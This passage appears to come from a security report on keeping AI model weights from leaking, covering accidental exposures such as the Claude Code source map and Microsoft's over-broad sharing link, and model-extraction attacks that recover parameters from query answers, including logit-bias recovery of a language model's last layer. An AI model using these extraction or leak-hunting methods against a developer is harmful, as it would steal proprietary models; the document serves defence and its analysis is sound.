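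The leak is hard to notice from inside, since employees can open the files either way. To detect it, the company has to request its own files from an outside computer without logging in, and treat every confidential file that comes back as a leak. Storage logs, if they are switched on, also show which files strangers have already fetched. Companies that do neither depend on outsiders to tell them. Security researchers discover misconfigured data stores more often than anyone else does, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey by the American telecommunications company Verizon. Verizon doesn't know how often someone less scrupulous had already found the data and kept a copy. Nolan adds that AI coding tools now make such files easier to find, because they can crawl a site and guess at its naming patterns.

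### Packages that contain too much

Five days after the first report, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code runs on customers' computers and sends requests to a Claude model that stays on Anthropic's servers. Developers usually compress such a program before release, which also makes it hard to read. To trace faults, they keep a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original. Version 2.1.88, released on npm, a public service for distributing software, included a source map (The Hacker News, 2026).

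TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code* cites someone who reposted the code as saying that the source map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's own cloud storage, which held 1,900 files with more than 500,000 lines. If that is right, two things went wrong: the package included the map, and strangers could download the archive. The map's reference to the archive would have been of little use if the archive had been locked.

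The security researcher Chaofan Shou posted his discovery on X on 31 March. Within hours, people had copied the whole codebase to several GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the version, but this did not remove the copies.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that the leak did not include the Claude model's weights, and Anthropic said it included no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leak exposed the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other programs and sets some of its limits. A competitor could learn a good deal from the harness about building a similar product, but could not run Claude with it.

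Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, but the denial isn't very reassuring, since it implies that the file passed through those safeguards. Nolan also reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, thirteen months before. Apple made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store site and anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code.

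The most useful control here is a list of the files that a package may contain. Many teams instead list the files to leave out, which fails as soon as a tool produces a file that nobody thought of. The release program should build the package, unpack it as a customer would and stop if it finds anything not on the permitted list. Before publication, it should also compare the package with the previous one, because an unfamiliar file type or a sudden jump in size is a sign of trouble.

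Checking a software package's size is a good way to detect parameters in it. The smallest complete copy of the main model at Larkfield, the invented developer with 157 copies of its model, takes up 0.5 terabytes. If Larkfield's release program blocks any package above 1 gigabyte, no complete copy can get out in a package. An adapter of a few hundred megabytes still could. Larkfield can prevent that by denying the machine that builds packages permission to read the weight store, so that the machine can't include any files from it.

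### Links that grant too much

A sharing link can give anyone who has it access to a private data store, even though the store still looks private to its administrators. Microsoft's AI researchers mistakenly shared such a link in 2020, and nobody disabled it for almost three years.

Researchers wanted to give the public some image-recognition models, which they stored in an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They created a link containing a signed token that grants access to anyone who holds it. The creator of such a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. This token covered the entire account and allowed full control. The researchers put the link in a public GitHub repository on 20 July 2020, as instructions for downloading the models.

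The security company Wiz found the link while searching for exposed cloud storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that, besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Downloading everything would have taken three and a half days at one gigabit per second. Microsoft (2023) confirmed the backups and messages, and said that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Neither company reported unpublished model weights in the account, and the models the link was meant to share were public anyway.

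The permission to write created a separate danger. The model files used a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced a model with a malicious version, and people who trusted Microsoft's repository would have downloaded and run it.

The original token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October somebody changed the date to 6 October 2051. Presumably a download had stopped working when the token expired, and setting a distant date was the quickest fix. Microsoft now recommends that such links last an hour or less, which works for a program that can request a new one but not for a download address in public instructions. For public downloads, Wiz's suggestion of a separate account for sharing works better. If the account contains only public files, a link that grants access to all of them reveals nothing confidential, though the link should still be read-only.

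These links are hard to detect because the user's browser signs Azure's most popular type of token, so Azure keeps no record that the token exists. An administrator can see it only when somebody uses it, and only after turning on logging for that account. To cancel one token, the administrator has to replace the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with that key. A company can avoid much of this by using types of token that it can manage centrally or that expire within seven days.

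Microsoft also scanned its public code for secrets. The scan detected the link, but the system wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

### Credentials in public code

Suppose a developer writes a short program that loads a private model from Hugging Face, a platform where companies store models. The program needs an access token, and the developer pastes it into the code to get a test running. They later delete it, but the code's history keeps every earlier version. When the code becomes public, its history usually does too, including the token.

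Wiz looked for such leftovers at 50 leading AI companies, and its *65% of Leading AI Companies Found with Verified Secret Leaks* reports that about two-thirds of them had leaked working credentials of some kind on GitHub. The searches went further than most scanners do, covering full histories, copies that developers had made of a project, and copies they had since deleted, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. Even a firm with 14 members and no public repositories had leaked secrets, while another with 60 public repositories had leaked none, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*.

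One finding in that survey came close to model disclosure. TechNadu's *Two-Thirds of Top AI 50 Companies Leaked Sensitive Data on GitHub* reports that a leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company dealt with the leak promptly. Most of the models were probably experiments and adapted versions, and nobody appears to have reported a stranger downloading them. Still, the mistake had made private parameters accessible to anyone who found the token.

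Most leaked AI credentials are less dangerous than that, because they only let someone use a model. The large totals in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) therefore don't measure how often parameters were exposed. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. These included 113,000 API keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The report also found that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked. Their owners either never learned of the leaks or removed the text without cancelling the credential, so it could still be used.

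Scanning code before it leaves the developer's laptop stops many of these leaks. The scan should block the upload, because people ignore warnings. Better still, a program can get a temporary credential from the machine it runs on, so the developer never sees it and can't paste it into the code. Larkfield can also make its weight store reject every request from outside its own network, so that a leaked token is useless by itself. If a valid token then arrives from an unfamiliar address, or suddenly tries to list every model in an account, the attempt fails and also suggests a leak.

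Outsiders often find a leaked credential before the company does, and they need somewhere to report it. According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, many of the companies in Wiz's survey lacked a proper channel for this. A company can set one up at very little cost by publishing an address and having someone read the mail.

### Test systems with weaker protection

Companies guard the systems their customers use but tend to treat test systems as temporary. For example, an engineer might copy a compressed model to a spare server for a realistic test, and a colleague might then open the server to the internet so that a partner can watch a demonstration. If both forget about the server when the project ends, the model stays exposed. Monitoring often covers only production systems, so the company may not be alerted.

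Nolan mentions that unreleased images and other media from game companies, including Epic Games and Nintendo, leaked through test servers or the networks that deliver files to users. Internal tools leak too. GitGuardian counted 80,000 secrets leaked on companies' own GitLab servers and on Docker registries, which store software packages that can contain models.

Most software tests don't need the real parameters. A file of the same size and structure, filled with random numbers, is enough to check that a server starts, loads the model and answers at the right speed. Someone who stole this file would learn the model's architecture but not its weights. The random numbers produce meaningless answers, so tests of the answers do need the real model, but they can go through the serving system. Any real copy still used for testing needs the same security as production and a server that shuts down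 on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Larkfield can look for copies that don't meet these requirements by scanning its own internet addresses from outside, in addition to the search by file size that its inventory already requires.

Such faults can go unfixed for months. Verizon found that companies took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in one set of cloud systems run by outside suppliers.

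### The arithmetic of repetition

Each of these mistakes is unlikely on any particular day, but a company gets many chances to make one. If each release has a probability *p* of disclosing something and the company makes *n* releases, the chance of at least one disclosure is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Larkfield makes 500 releases a year, counting software packages and model updates. If the probability *p* of an error in each release is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, in a year and 78% over three years. A check that catches nine errors in ten reduces *p* to 1 in 10,000 and the yearly chance to about 5%.

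| Arrangement | Errors that get through per 100,000 releases | Chance of at least one leak in 500 releases |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 39% |
| Reminders that halve the number of errors | 50 | 22% |
| One independent check that catches nine in ten | 10 | 5% |
| Two independent checks, each catching nine in ten | 1 | 0.5% |
| One check that never sees 30% of errors and catches nine in ten of the rest | 37 | 17% |
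| Two checks with that same blind spot | 30.7 | 14% |

The third and fourth rows assume that a check is as likely to catch an error everyone else missed as any other error. In practice, checks often miss the same things. If a developer forgets that a tool produces source maps, a reviewer who reads the developer's list of files may well forget too. When checks share a blind spot, the second barely improves on the first (17% becomes 14%), and a third would add almost nothing. Blind spots can be large. GitGuardian reports that companies miss 46% of critical secrets if they rank leaks only by whether a test confirms that the secret works.

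A check that works differently from the person or program that made the error is more useful than another reviewer. For example, opening the finished package on a clean machine shows what it contains, regardless of what anybody believed was in it. AI review may not be independent in this way. Fortune (2026) relays an account by Anthropic's Boris Cherny in which Claude writes code and a team of Claude instances with different personas reviews it before a human approves it. Cherny says the reviewers catch "pretty much every bug". That may be true of ordinary bugs, but a different persona doesn't change the model's parameters, so author and reviewer may share habits that neither notices. Nobody has shown that this contributed to the Claude Code leak.

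A check also helps only if somebody acts on the result. Microsoft's scanner detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false alarm, so the scan did not stop the exposure.

The formula also assumes that errors in different releases are unrelated. Suppose Larkfield builds its 500 releases from 50 templates, using each one ten times. If 1 template in 1,000 is faulty, the average number of bad releases stays the same, but the chance of at least one in a year falls to about 5%. When a faulty template is used, ten releases in a row contain the file. Nobody can take parameters back after the first release, so fewer, larger accidents are preferable.

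The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. GitGuardian found secrets in 1.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in 2025, and in 3.2% of those written with Claude Code. It warns against blaming the tool alone, since developers still decide what to publish. These rates can't replace Larkfield's *p*, because they include hobbyists and most of the secrets would not give access to a model, but they suggest that 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Larkfield could estimate *p* itself by counting the errors its checks catch, and by occasionally planting a harmless forbidden file to see whether the checks catch it.

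### What the figures on human error count

Most breaches that involve a "human element" also involve an attacker, so their share of all breaches is the wrong figure for mistakes of the kind described here. People who sell security training often cite this share, which is 62% in the 2026 edition of Verizon's breach report. In the previous edition's breakdown of the human element, misuse of credentials appeared in 32% of breaches, manipulation such as fraudulent email in 23%, errors in 14% and contact with malicious software in 7% (reproduced in DomainTools, 2025).

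Verizon's narrower category, "Miscellaneous Errors", fits better. It contains 1,750 of more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, or about 8%. The most common errors were sending data to the wrong recipient, misconfiguring a system and losing something, followed closely by accidental publication.

The share of breaches caused by errors fell from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025, but this doesn't show that people have become more careful. Verizon writes that the number of these breaches rose slightly. The share can fall while the number rises if the total grew faster, and Verizon had greatly expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion and espionage campaigns. Who makes the errors also varies between editions. End-users accounted for 87% of errors in the 2024 edition's chapter *Miscellaneous Errors*, while developers and system administrators join them at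 the top of the list in 2026.

Verizon's count is a poor guide to the risk for weights, for two reasons. It includes only confirmed disclosures to an unauthorised party, so it omits a data store that was publicly accessible for a year if there is no proof that anyone read it. Also, 98% of the error breaches involved personal data, probably in part because many laws require companies to report the loss of personal data. A company that accidentally exposed a checkpoint might have no such duty, in which case the exposure would not appear in the figures.

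### Training compared with controls

Simulated attacks give a rough idea of how many mistakes people still make after training. Verizon describes training with simulated fraudulent emails as widespread, yet the median campaign still gets 1.4% of recipients to click. At Larkfield, with 400 employees, that is five or six people per message. Clicking on a link is a different mistake from publishing a file, and the figure doesn't show how many would have clicked without training. But since regular practice doesn't bring errors close to zero, a yearly course probably won't either. In the table above, reminders that halve the error rate leave a 22% chance of a leak each year, assuming people don't start to forget them.

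Controls that remove the opportunity for disclosure don't depend on anyone's attention. If the release machine cannot read the weight store, the parameters stay inside the company even when a tired engineer packages the wrong folder. A leak would also require an error in the machine's permissions. Larkfield should first spend money and effort on such controls for the few routes by which a whole model could leave. One drawback is that a company that sometimes publishes models on purpose needs a separate route for those releases, with approval by two people. An administrator can also switch a control off to meet a deadline and forget to restore it, so changes to the controls need the same approval.

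Training is still useful for what controls don't cover. No software can anticipate every wrong recipient, and an employee who knows what a parameter file looks like may recognise one in a shared folder. Employees also need to know whom to tell, and to believe that reporting their own mistake won't end their career, because one copy can become thousands within an hour. Since developers and administrators set up the storage and build the packages, their training should cover the specific tools they use and those tools' defaults, such as the CMS making uploads public, which a general lecture on confidentiality would not have covered.

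Controls can also lead people to make new mistakes. In 60% of the breaches that Verizon classifies separately as insider misuse of access, the motive was convenience, as when someone emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Employees also use unapproved AI tools as a shortcut. They submitted source code to these tools more often than any other type of data, and 3.2% of the policy violations that Verizon examined involved research or technical documents. If engineers have to wait three days for permission to share a large file, some will make their own link, which may look much like Microsoft's. Larkfield therefore needs an approved way to share files that is at least as quick as the unsafe one.

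## Limiting what a model's answers reveal about its parameters

The measures described so far keep the parameter file inside the company. But a model calculates every answer from its parameters, so someone who collects enough answers can sometimes work out what the parameters are. ENISA classifies this as an "oracle" attack. A few lines of school algebra are enough to extract the parameters of the smallest models, while the best-documented attack on commercial language models recovered a single layer.

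### Three answers that reveal a whole model

Logistic regression is a simple model that turns a few inputs into a probability. A lender might use it to estimate whether a customer will repay a loan. With two inputs, the model has two weights and a constant called the bias, and its answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}$$

Anyone who receives *p* can recover the sum in this formula's exponent, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, by computing ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose an outsider asks three questions.

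| Inputs | Answer *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1, so *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5, so *w*₂ = 0.5 |

If a model has one weight for each of its *d* inputs and one bias, an outsider can recover the entire model from *d* + 1 exact answers, provided that none of those answers could be worked out from the others.

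Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on models they had trained themselves, including some on Amazon's prediction service. Recovering their two-class models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. Recovering a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The amount of training data made no difference, so a model with ten inputs would need only eleven answers even if it had been trained on a million customer records.

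The services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned probabilities with many decimal places. Rounding them makes this attack perhaps twenty times longer but doesn't change its result. If the toy model's answers are rounded to one decimal place, they become 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, and the same calculation gives a bias of −0.85 and weights of 1.69 and 0.44, which is a poor copy. But the outsider can recover exact equations by asking more questions. As *x*₁ rises from 0, the rounded answer changes from 0.4 to 0.5 where the true probability is 0.45, which gives one such equation. Each question halves the interval that contains the change, so twenty questions locate it to about a millionth.

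A service can go further and return only a decision, "yes" if *p* is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. In the toy model the decision changes at *x*₁ = 0.5 when *x*₂ is 0, and at *x*₂ = 2 when *x*₁ is 0. These two points fix the proportions of the bias and the two weights but not their size, since a model with a bias of −2 and weights of 4 and 1 makes the same decisions. The outsider can therefore copy every decision but not the probabilities. On larger models, Tramèr and colleagues matched more than 99% of decisions in this way, using up to 100 times as many queries as when they could see probabilities.

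### Kinks in small neural networks

A neural network combines many small units in layers. In one common type, each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or else passes on zero. Engineers call this a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A network with two of them might be

$$f = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1+0.5x_2-1) + \max(0,\ x_1+x_2+5)$$

As the inputs change, the output follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, which puts a kink in the line. The first unit switches on at the point (0.5, 0). Just before it, the output has a slope of 1 in the direction of *x*₁ and 1 in the direction of *x*₂. Just after it, the slopes are 7 and 2.5. The second unit contributes the same amount to the slopes on both sides, so the changes of 6 and 1.5 come from the first unit alone, and they are in the same ratio as its weights, 2 and 0.5. The position of the kink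 then gives the bias, which is −3 on the scale where the weights are 6 and 1.5.

An attacker who sees only *f* can't separate the factor of 3 from the unit's own weights, but doesn't need to, because a unit with weights 6 and 1.5 and bias −3, multiplied by 1, produces exactly the same output. The attacker does have to determine separately on which side of the kink the unit is active, because a unit with weights −6 and −1.5 that switches *off* at this point would cause the same change in slope. After recovering the whole first layer, the attacker can calculate the second layer's inputs and repeat the procedure there.

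*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares extracting a model's parameters through queries to codebreaking. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an opponent who chooses the inputs, and the designers of neural networks don't consider such an opponent. According to the paper, it would therefore have been surprising if networks had resisted. The paper's attack copied a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, but it could rarely extract parameters beyond the third layer.

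### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 needed

Depth was the main obstacle until Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, copied networks with eight hidden layers. Each layer had only 8 or 16 units, giving the networks between about 6,800 and 25,100 parameters. For the networks with 8 units per layer, the attack recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's over 73% of the input space. The attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received the complete raw output at 64-bit precision. A trillion-parameter language model is about 40 million times as large as the largest of these networks.

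Other researchers reported a more impressive result in 2024, recovering a network with eight layers of 256 units, or 1.2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that these researchers already knew the absolute values of the weights and had to find only the signs, so they had more than query access.

An attacker doesn't always need to know a network's architecture to extract its parameters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the number of units in a layer and run part of the attack on that guess. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in a row of zeros, one for each extra unit, so they can work out each layer's width as they go. They still need raw outputs, and they tested only fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit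 in the next. For such networks, keeping the architecture secret gives a developer little protection.

The first defence designed specifically against these attacks was also soon broken. TraintoDefend, published in 2025, trains pairs of units to have similar weights, in the hope that they'll switch on together and blur each other's kinks. Existing attacks failed to copy the protected networks within 48 hours. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that units with similar weights often still switch at different points. The old attack had failed at a later step, where it sorts its measurements by unit. It assigned two measurements to the same unit if enough of their weights matched, so it mixed up similar units.

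Wu and colleagues replaced that step with a comparison of all the weights and the bias together. This raised recovery of the protected layer's weights, up to scale, from 0% to 100% on six small digit-recognition networks. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, sees raw outputs and faces no query limits or monitoring. Their result covers only the protected layer, but the defence relied on that layer to protect the rest, because existing attacks recover a network one layer at a time.

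In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (October 2026) tried to rebuild networks from their decisions alone, but their program also read the networks' gradients (the exact slopes), their internal values and some of the true weights. They acknowledge this and call the method "assisted extraction". Even with more information than ordinary query access provides, their copies of two networks that classify small photographs agreed with the originals on only 56.40% and 58.29% of decisions.

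None of these methods carries over to language models, for reasons listed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). Customers send text rather than numbers they can change by tiny amounts, so they can't search along a line of inputs for a kink. Language models also use other kinds of unit and components that the attacks can't handle, return answers of limited precision, and are many orders of magnitude larger.

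### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore began at the other end of the model. Just before a language model chooses a token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of hidden numbers, **h**. The length of this list is the model's width. A matrix **W** then turns the hidden numbers into logits, the raw scores for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

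The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of 1, **W** might be (1, 2, −1). A question that leads to the hidden number 3 then gives the scores (3, 6, −3), and one that leads to 0.5 gives (0.5, 1, −0.5). Every answer is a multiple of every other, so an outsider who sees only the scores can tell that a single hidden number lies behind them. With a width of 2, the answers would fill a plane in the three-dimensional space of possible scores, and any third answer would be a combination of two earlier ones. For a real model, the outsider collects full lists of scores until each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the width.

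The same lists give **W**, with one ambiguity. The scores (3, 6, −3) could come from **W** = (1, 2, −1) and a hidden number of 3, or from **W** = (2, 4, −2) and a hidden number of 1.5. For larger widths, an invertible square matrix **G** takes the place of the factor 2:

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G})(\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{h})$$

Both sides produce identical answers, so no number of questions about the scores can separate **W** from **WG**.

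On six openly published models, whose widths anyone can check, the method's estimate of the width was within 1 for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the answers. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push one group of tokens after another into the top five, read the values and subtracted the bias. OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the model widths they recovered.

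| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering **W** |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the last two widths, but another group was working on the same idea. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 answers from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000. From these they estimated that the width was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers would raise the measurement. The guess is plausible, but the convention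 is weak evidence, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. From the guessed width, they also guessed that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width do.

The attacker obtains only a small part of a large model. In a trillion-parameter model with a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, **W** contains 3.3 billion numbers, or 0.33% of the parameters. The attacker has slightly less than this, because the unknown matrix **G** accounts for 268 million of those numbers. The share is larger for smaller models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, **W** makes up just under 2% of the parameters.

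This one layer is not enough to run a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath, because the calculations there are no longer linear. They suggested that an attacker might remove the ambiguity when developers store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, as they often do, because only one choice of **G** should turn the recovered numbers into properly rounded ones. Finding that **G** is very hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

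### What providers changed and what they return now

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The research gives a fairly good idea of which changes help.

Hiding log-probabilities while keeping the bias makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can increase the bias on a token until the model picks it, then work out the score from the amount needed. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that obtaining the full set of score lists for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,000 without log-probabilities and $500 with them. The higher price might deter a student but not a competitor. Anyone who pays it can also publish the result, which lets others reconstruct a full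 list of scores from about 800 queries instead of 25,000.

Removing the bias works much better, because the bias let an attacker read thousands of scores for the same question. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists without it. Some services still show the twenty most likely tokens, but these are too few. In a model of width 16,384, each new question adds 16,384 unknown hidden numbers but only twenty equations, so asking more questions doesn't help, at least for attacks that rely on this linear structure.

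The drawback is that customers use the bias for legitimate purposes, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues propose replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which preserves the most common use and prevents the attack. Another compromise lets customers use either the bias or log-probabilities, but not both in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

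Adding random noise to the scores is less attractive. If the service draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can repeat a question 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise tenfold. Noise strong enough to withstand averaging would also spoil the scores for customers. OpenAI's answers already varied slightly in 2024, probably because different machines ran the model, and Finlayson and colleagues sorted the variants. They estimated that the variation raised the number of queries needed for one full list from 25,000 to 133,000.

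A developer that mainly wants to hide a model's width can add false dimensions to the last layer. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024, with a negligible effect on its predictions.

The two groups disagreed about whether providers should do any of this. Finlayson and colleagues considered the leak more useful than harmful. The set of possible score lists changes with almost any change to the weights, so customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly replaced the model they were paying for. They also argued that the width alone doesn't help a competitor build a better model. That argument is reasonable for the width but weaker for the interface as a whole, because a future attack might extract more from the same scores, and a provider can't take back the answers it has already sent.

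Interfaces now reveal less than they did in early 2024, although practice varies. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, April 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return no probabilities, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns the top five, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return the top twenty. The paper is about training data leakage, so it doesn't record whether each service also lets users add a bias, which matters more here. Newer models have appeared since, and a provider can change its settings with any release.

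Larkfield, the fictional developer, can protect its last layer by letting users forbid tokens but not adjust their bias, and by returning at most twenty log-probabilities. It should then review every new setting before launch, because the features that made the 2024 attacks possible looked harmless. Tramèr and colleagues exploited another harmless-looking feature in 2016. Some services accepted queries with missing inputs, which made it easier to map a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests.

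### A ceiling on what answers can carry

Attacks improve, so it helps to know what no attack could do. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 = 17.6 bits of information. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each come to 8 trillion bits. Suppose these bits are incompressible, meaning that nobody can work out any of them from the others or from public knowledge. An attacker who sees only text then needs at least

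$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{17.6} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{11}$$

tokens, or about 450 billion. Clever questions don't lower this figure, because the attacker already knows the questions and learns only from the answers.

The ceiling depends heavily on what the interface returns with each token. The following figures assume that unrounded scores take up 32 bits.

| Returned for each token generated | Bits at most | Tokens needed for 8 trillion bits |
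|---|---|---|
| The token only | 17.6 | 450 billion |
| The top five tokens with their scores | 248 | 32 billion |
| The top twenty with probabilities rounded to two decimals | 485 | 16 billion |
| The top twenty with their scores | 992 | 8 billion |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 6.4 million | 1.25 million |

Rounding the top twenty probabilities only doubles the number of tokens needed, because the names of the twenty tokens carry much of the information. Hiding both the names and the probabilities increases the number of tokens needed more than fiftyfold.

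Biswas and colleagues warn that the number of bits in one answer limits only that answer and does not set a minimum for recovering the parameters. Deriving such a minimum requires assuming that the parameters are incompressible, which is rarely completely true. If a 4-bit version of the model is good enough for the attacker, the requirement falls to about 230 billion tokens. If the model is adapted from an openly published one, the attacker lacks only the adaptation. A 200-megabyte adapter file contains 1.6 billion bits, which could fit into 91 million tokens, and a busy customer might receive that many in a few weeks.

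Even 450 billion tokens is not an enormous number. Larkfield's servers produce a million tokens per second, so they generate that many in a little over five days. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 450 billion tokens would cost $4.5 million, which a state could easily afford and which is far less than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

Large models are protected in practice because nobody is known to have come close to the bound. Anyone with another good model can largely predict ordinary answers, so each token gives them much less than 17.6 bits of new information. If each token revealed 1 bit about the parameters, an attacker would need 8 trillion tokens, which would cost $80 million. The attacker would still have to find a trillion numbers that fit all the answers, and no published method can do this for a large language model. Future methods might be able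 to, but the bound would still apply to them.

The calculation also covers only the answers, but response times and error messages can carry information too. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

### Why the ceiling does not stop distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a parent model's answers without needing the parent's parameters. Someone could ask the toy logistic model a thousand random questions and train a decision tree on the answers. The tree would agree with the original on nearly every new question, but it would not contain the parameters −1, 2 and 0.5. With large language models, the student usually starts from an openly published model that already handles language well, so the parent's answers only have to change how it responds.

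Training a student model on the parent's answers takes far less information than copying the parent's parameters. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens and at most 17.6 billion bits, or 0.22% of the information in the parameters. At $10 per million tokens, they cost $10,000. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources. Results like this depend on how closely the test resembles the student's training questions.

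American complaints about Chinese companies concern this kind of copying. China's reply that its developers have not used distillation unfairly leaves open whether they have used it. Companies also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so much of the dispute is about whether the Chinese companies had permission.

Outsiders can't easily determine whether a developer deliberately trained its model on another model's answers. The strongest evidence would be logs from the company whose model was allegedly copied, showing groups of accounts that asked systematic questions and linking those accounts to a particular developer. Similar answers from the two models are weaker evidence, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, and any developer that collects web pages will train on some of it by accident. The House Homeland Security Committee's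 claim that such copying explains *much* of China's apparent progress is even harder to support, because that would require comparing models trained with and without the disputed answers, which only the accused companies could do.

Hiding probabilities hinders distillation more than any other interface limit, because a student model learns more from a full list of scores than from a single chosen token. But student models still learn well enough from text, which a provider can't withhold from its customers. The provider can withhold the model's intermediate reasoning and return only the conclusion. This leaves a student model less to imitate, but it also makes the answer harder for an honest customer to check.

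### Quotas, identity checks and monitoring

A quota limits how much one customer can collect. Suppose Larkfield allows each account 10 million tokens per day. A single account would need about 123 years to receive 450 billion tokens, but only 100 days to receive the billion tokens in the distillation example. A distiller with 100 accounts would finish in a day. Larkfield can't lower the quota much, because a legitimate company with a busy help desk may use as many tokens.

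A quota can be tighter if it applies to one unusual feature. If Larkfield had to keep the adjustable bias for some customers, it could cap the number of scores anyone may read for the same question below the model's width. Carlini and colleagues considered this and found several problems. The cap must not depend on the true width, or it would reveal that width. The service would have to remember every customer's past questions. Since an attacker can spread the work over many accounts, the service would also have to compare questions across all customers, who may not want their questions pooled.

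Identity checks make quotas more effective by making additional accounts harder to get. A distiller can open a hundred accounts for almost nothing if each requires only an email address. If each requires a company registration and a payment card in the same name, the distiller has to set up companies, borrow other people's identities or buy stolen access, all of which leave traces. The checks are weakest where Larkfield sells through resellers, because it sees a single large customer and not the people behind it. A reseller should either verify its customers to the same standard or pass on a separate identifier for each one, so that Larkfield can apply its quotas individually.

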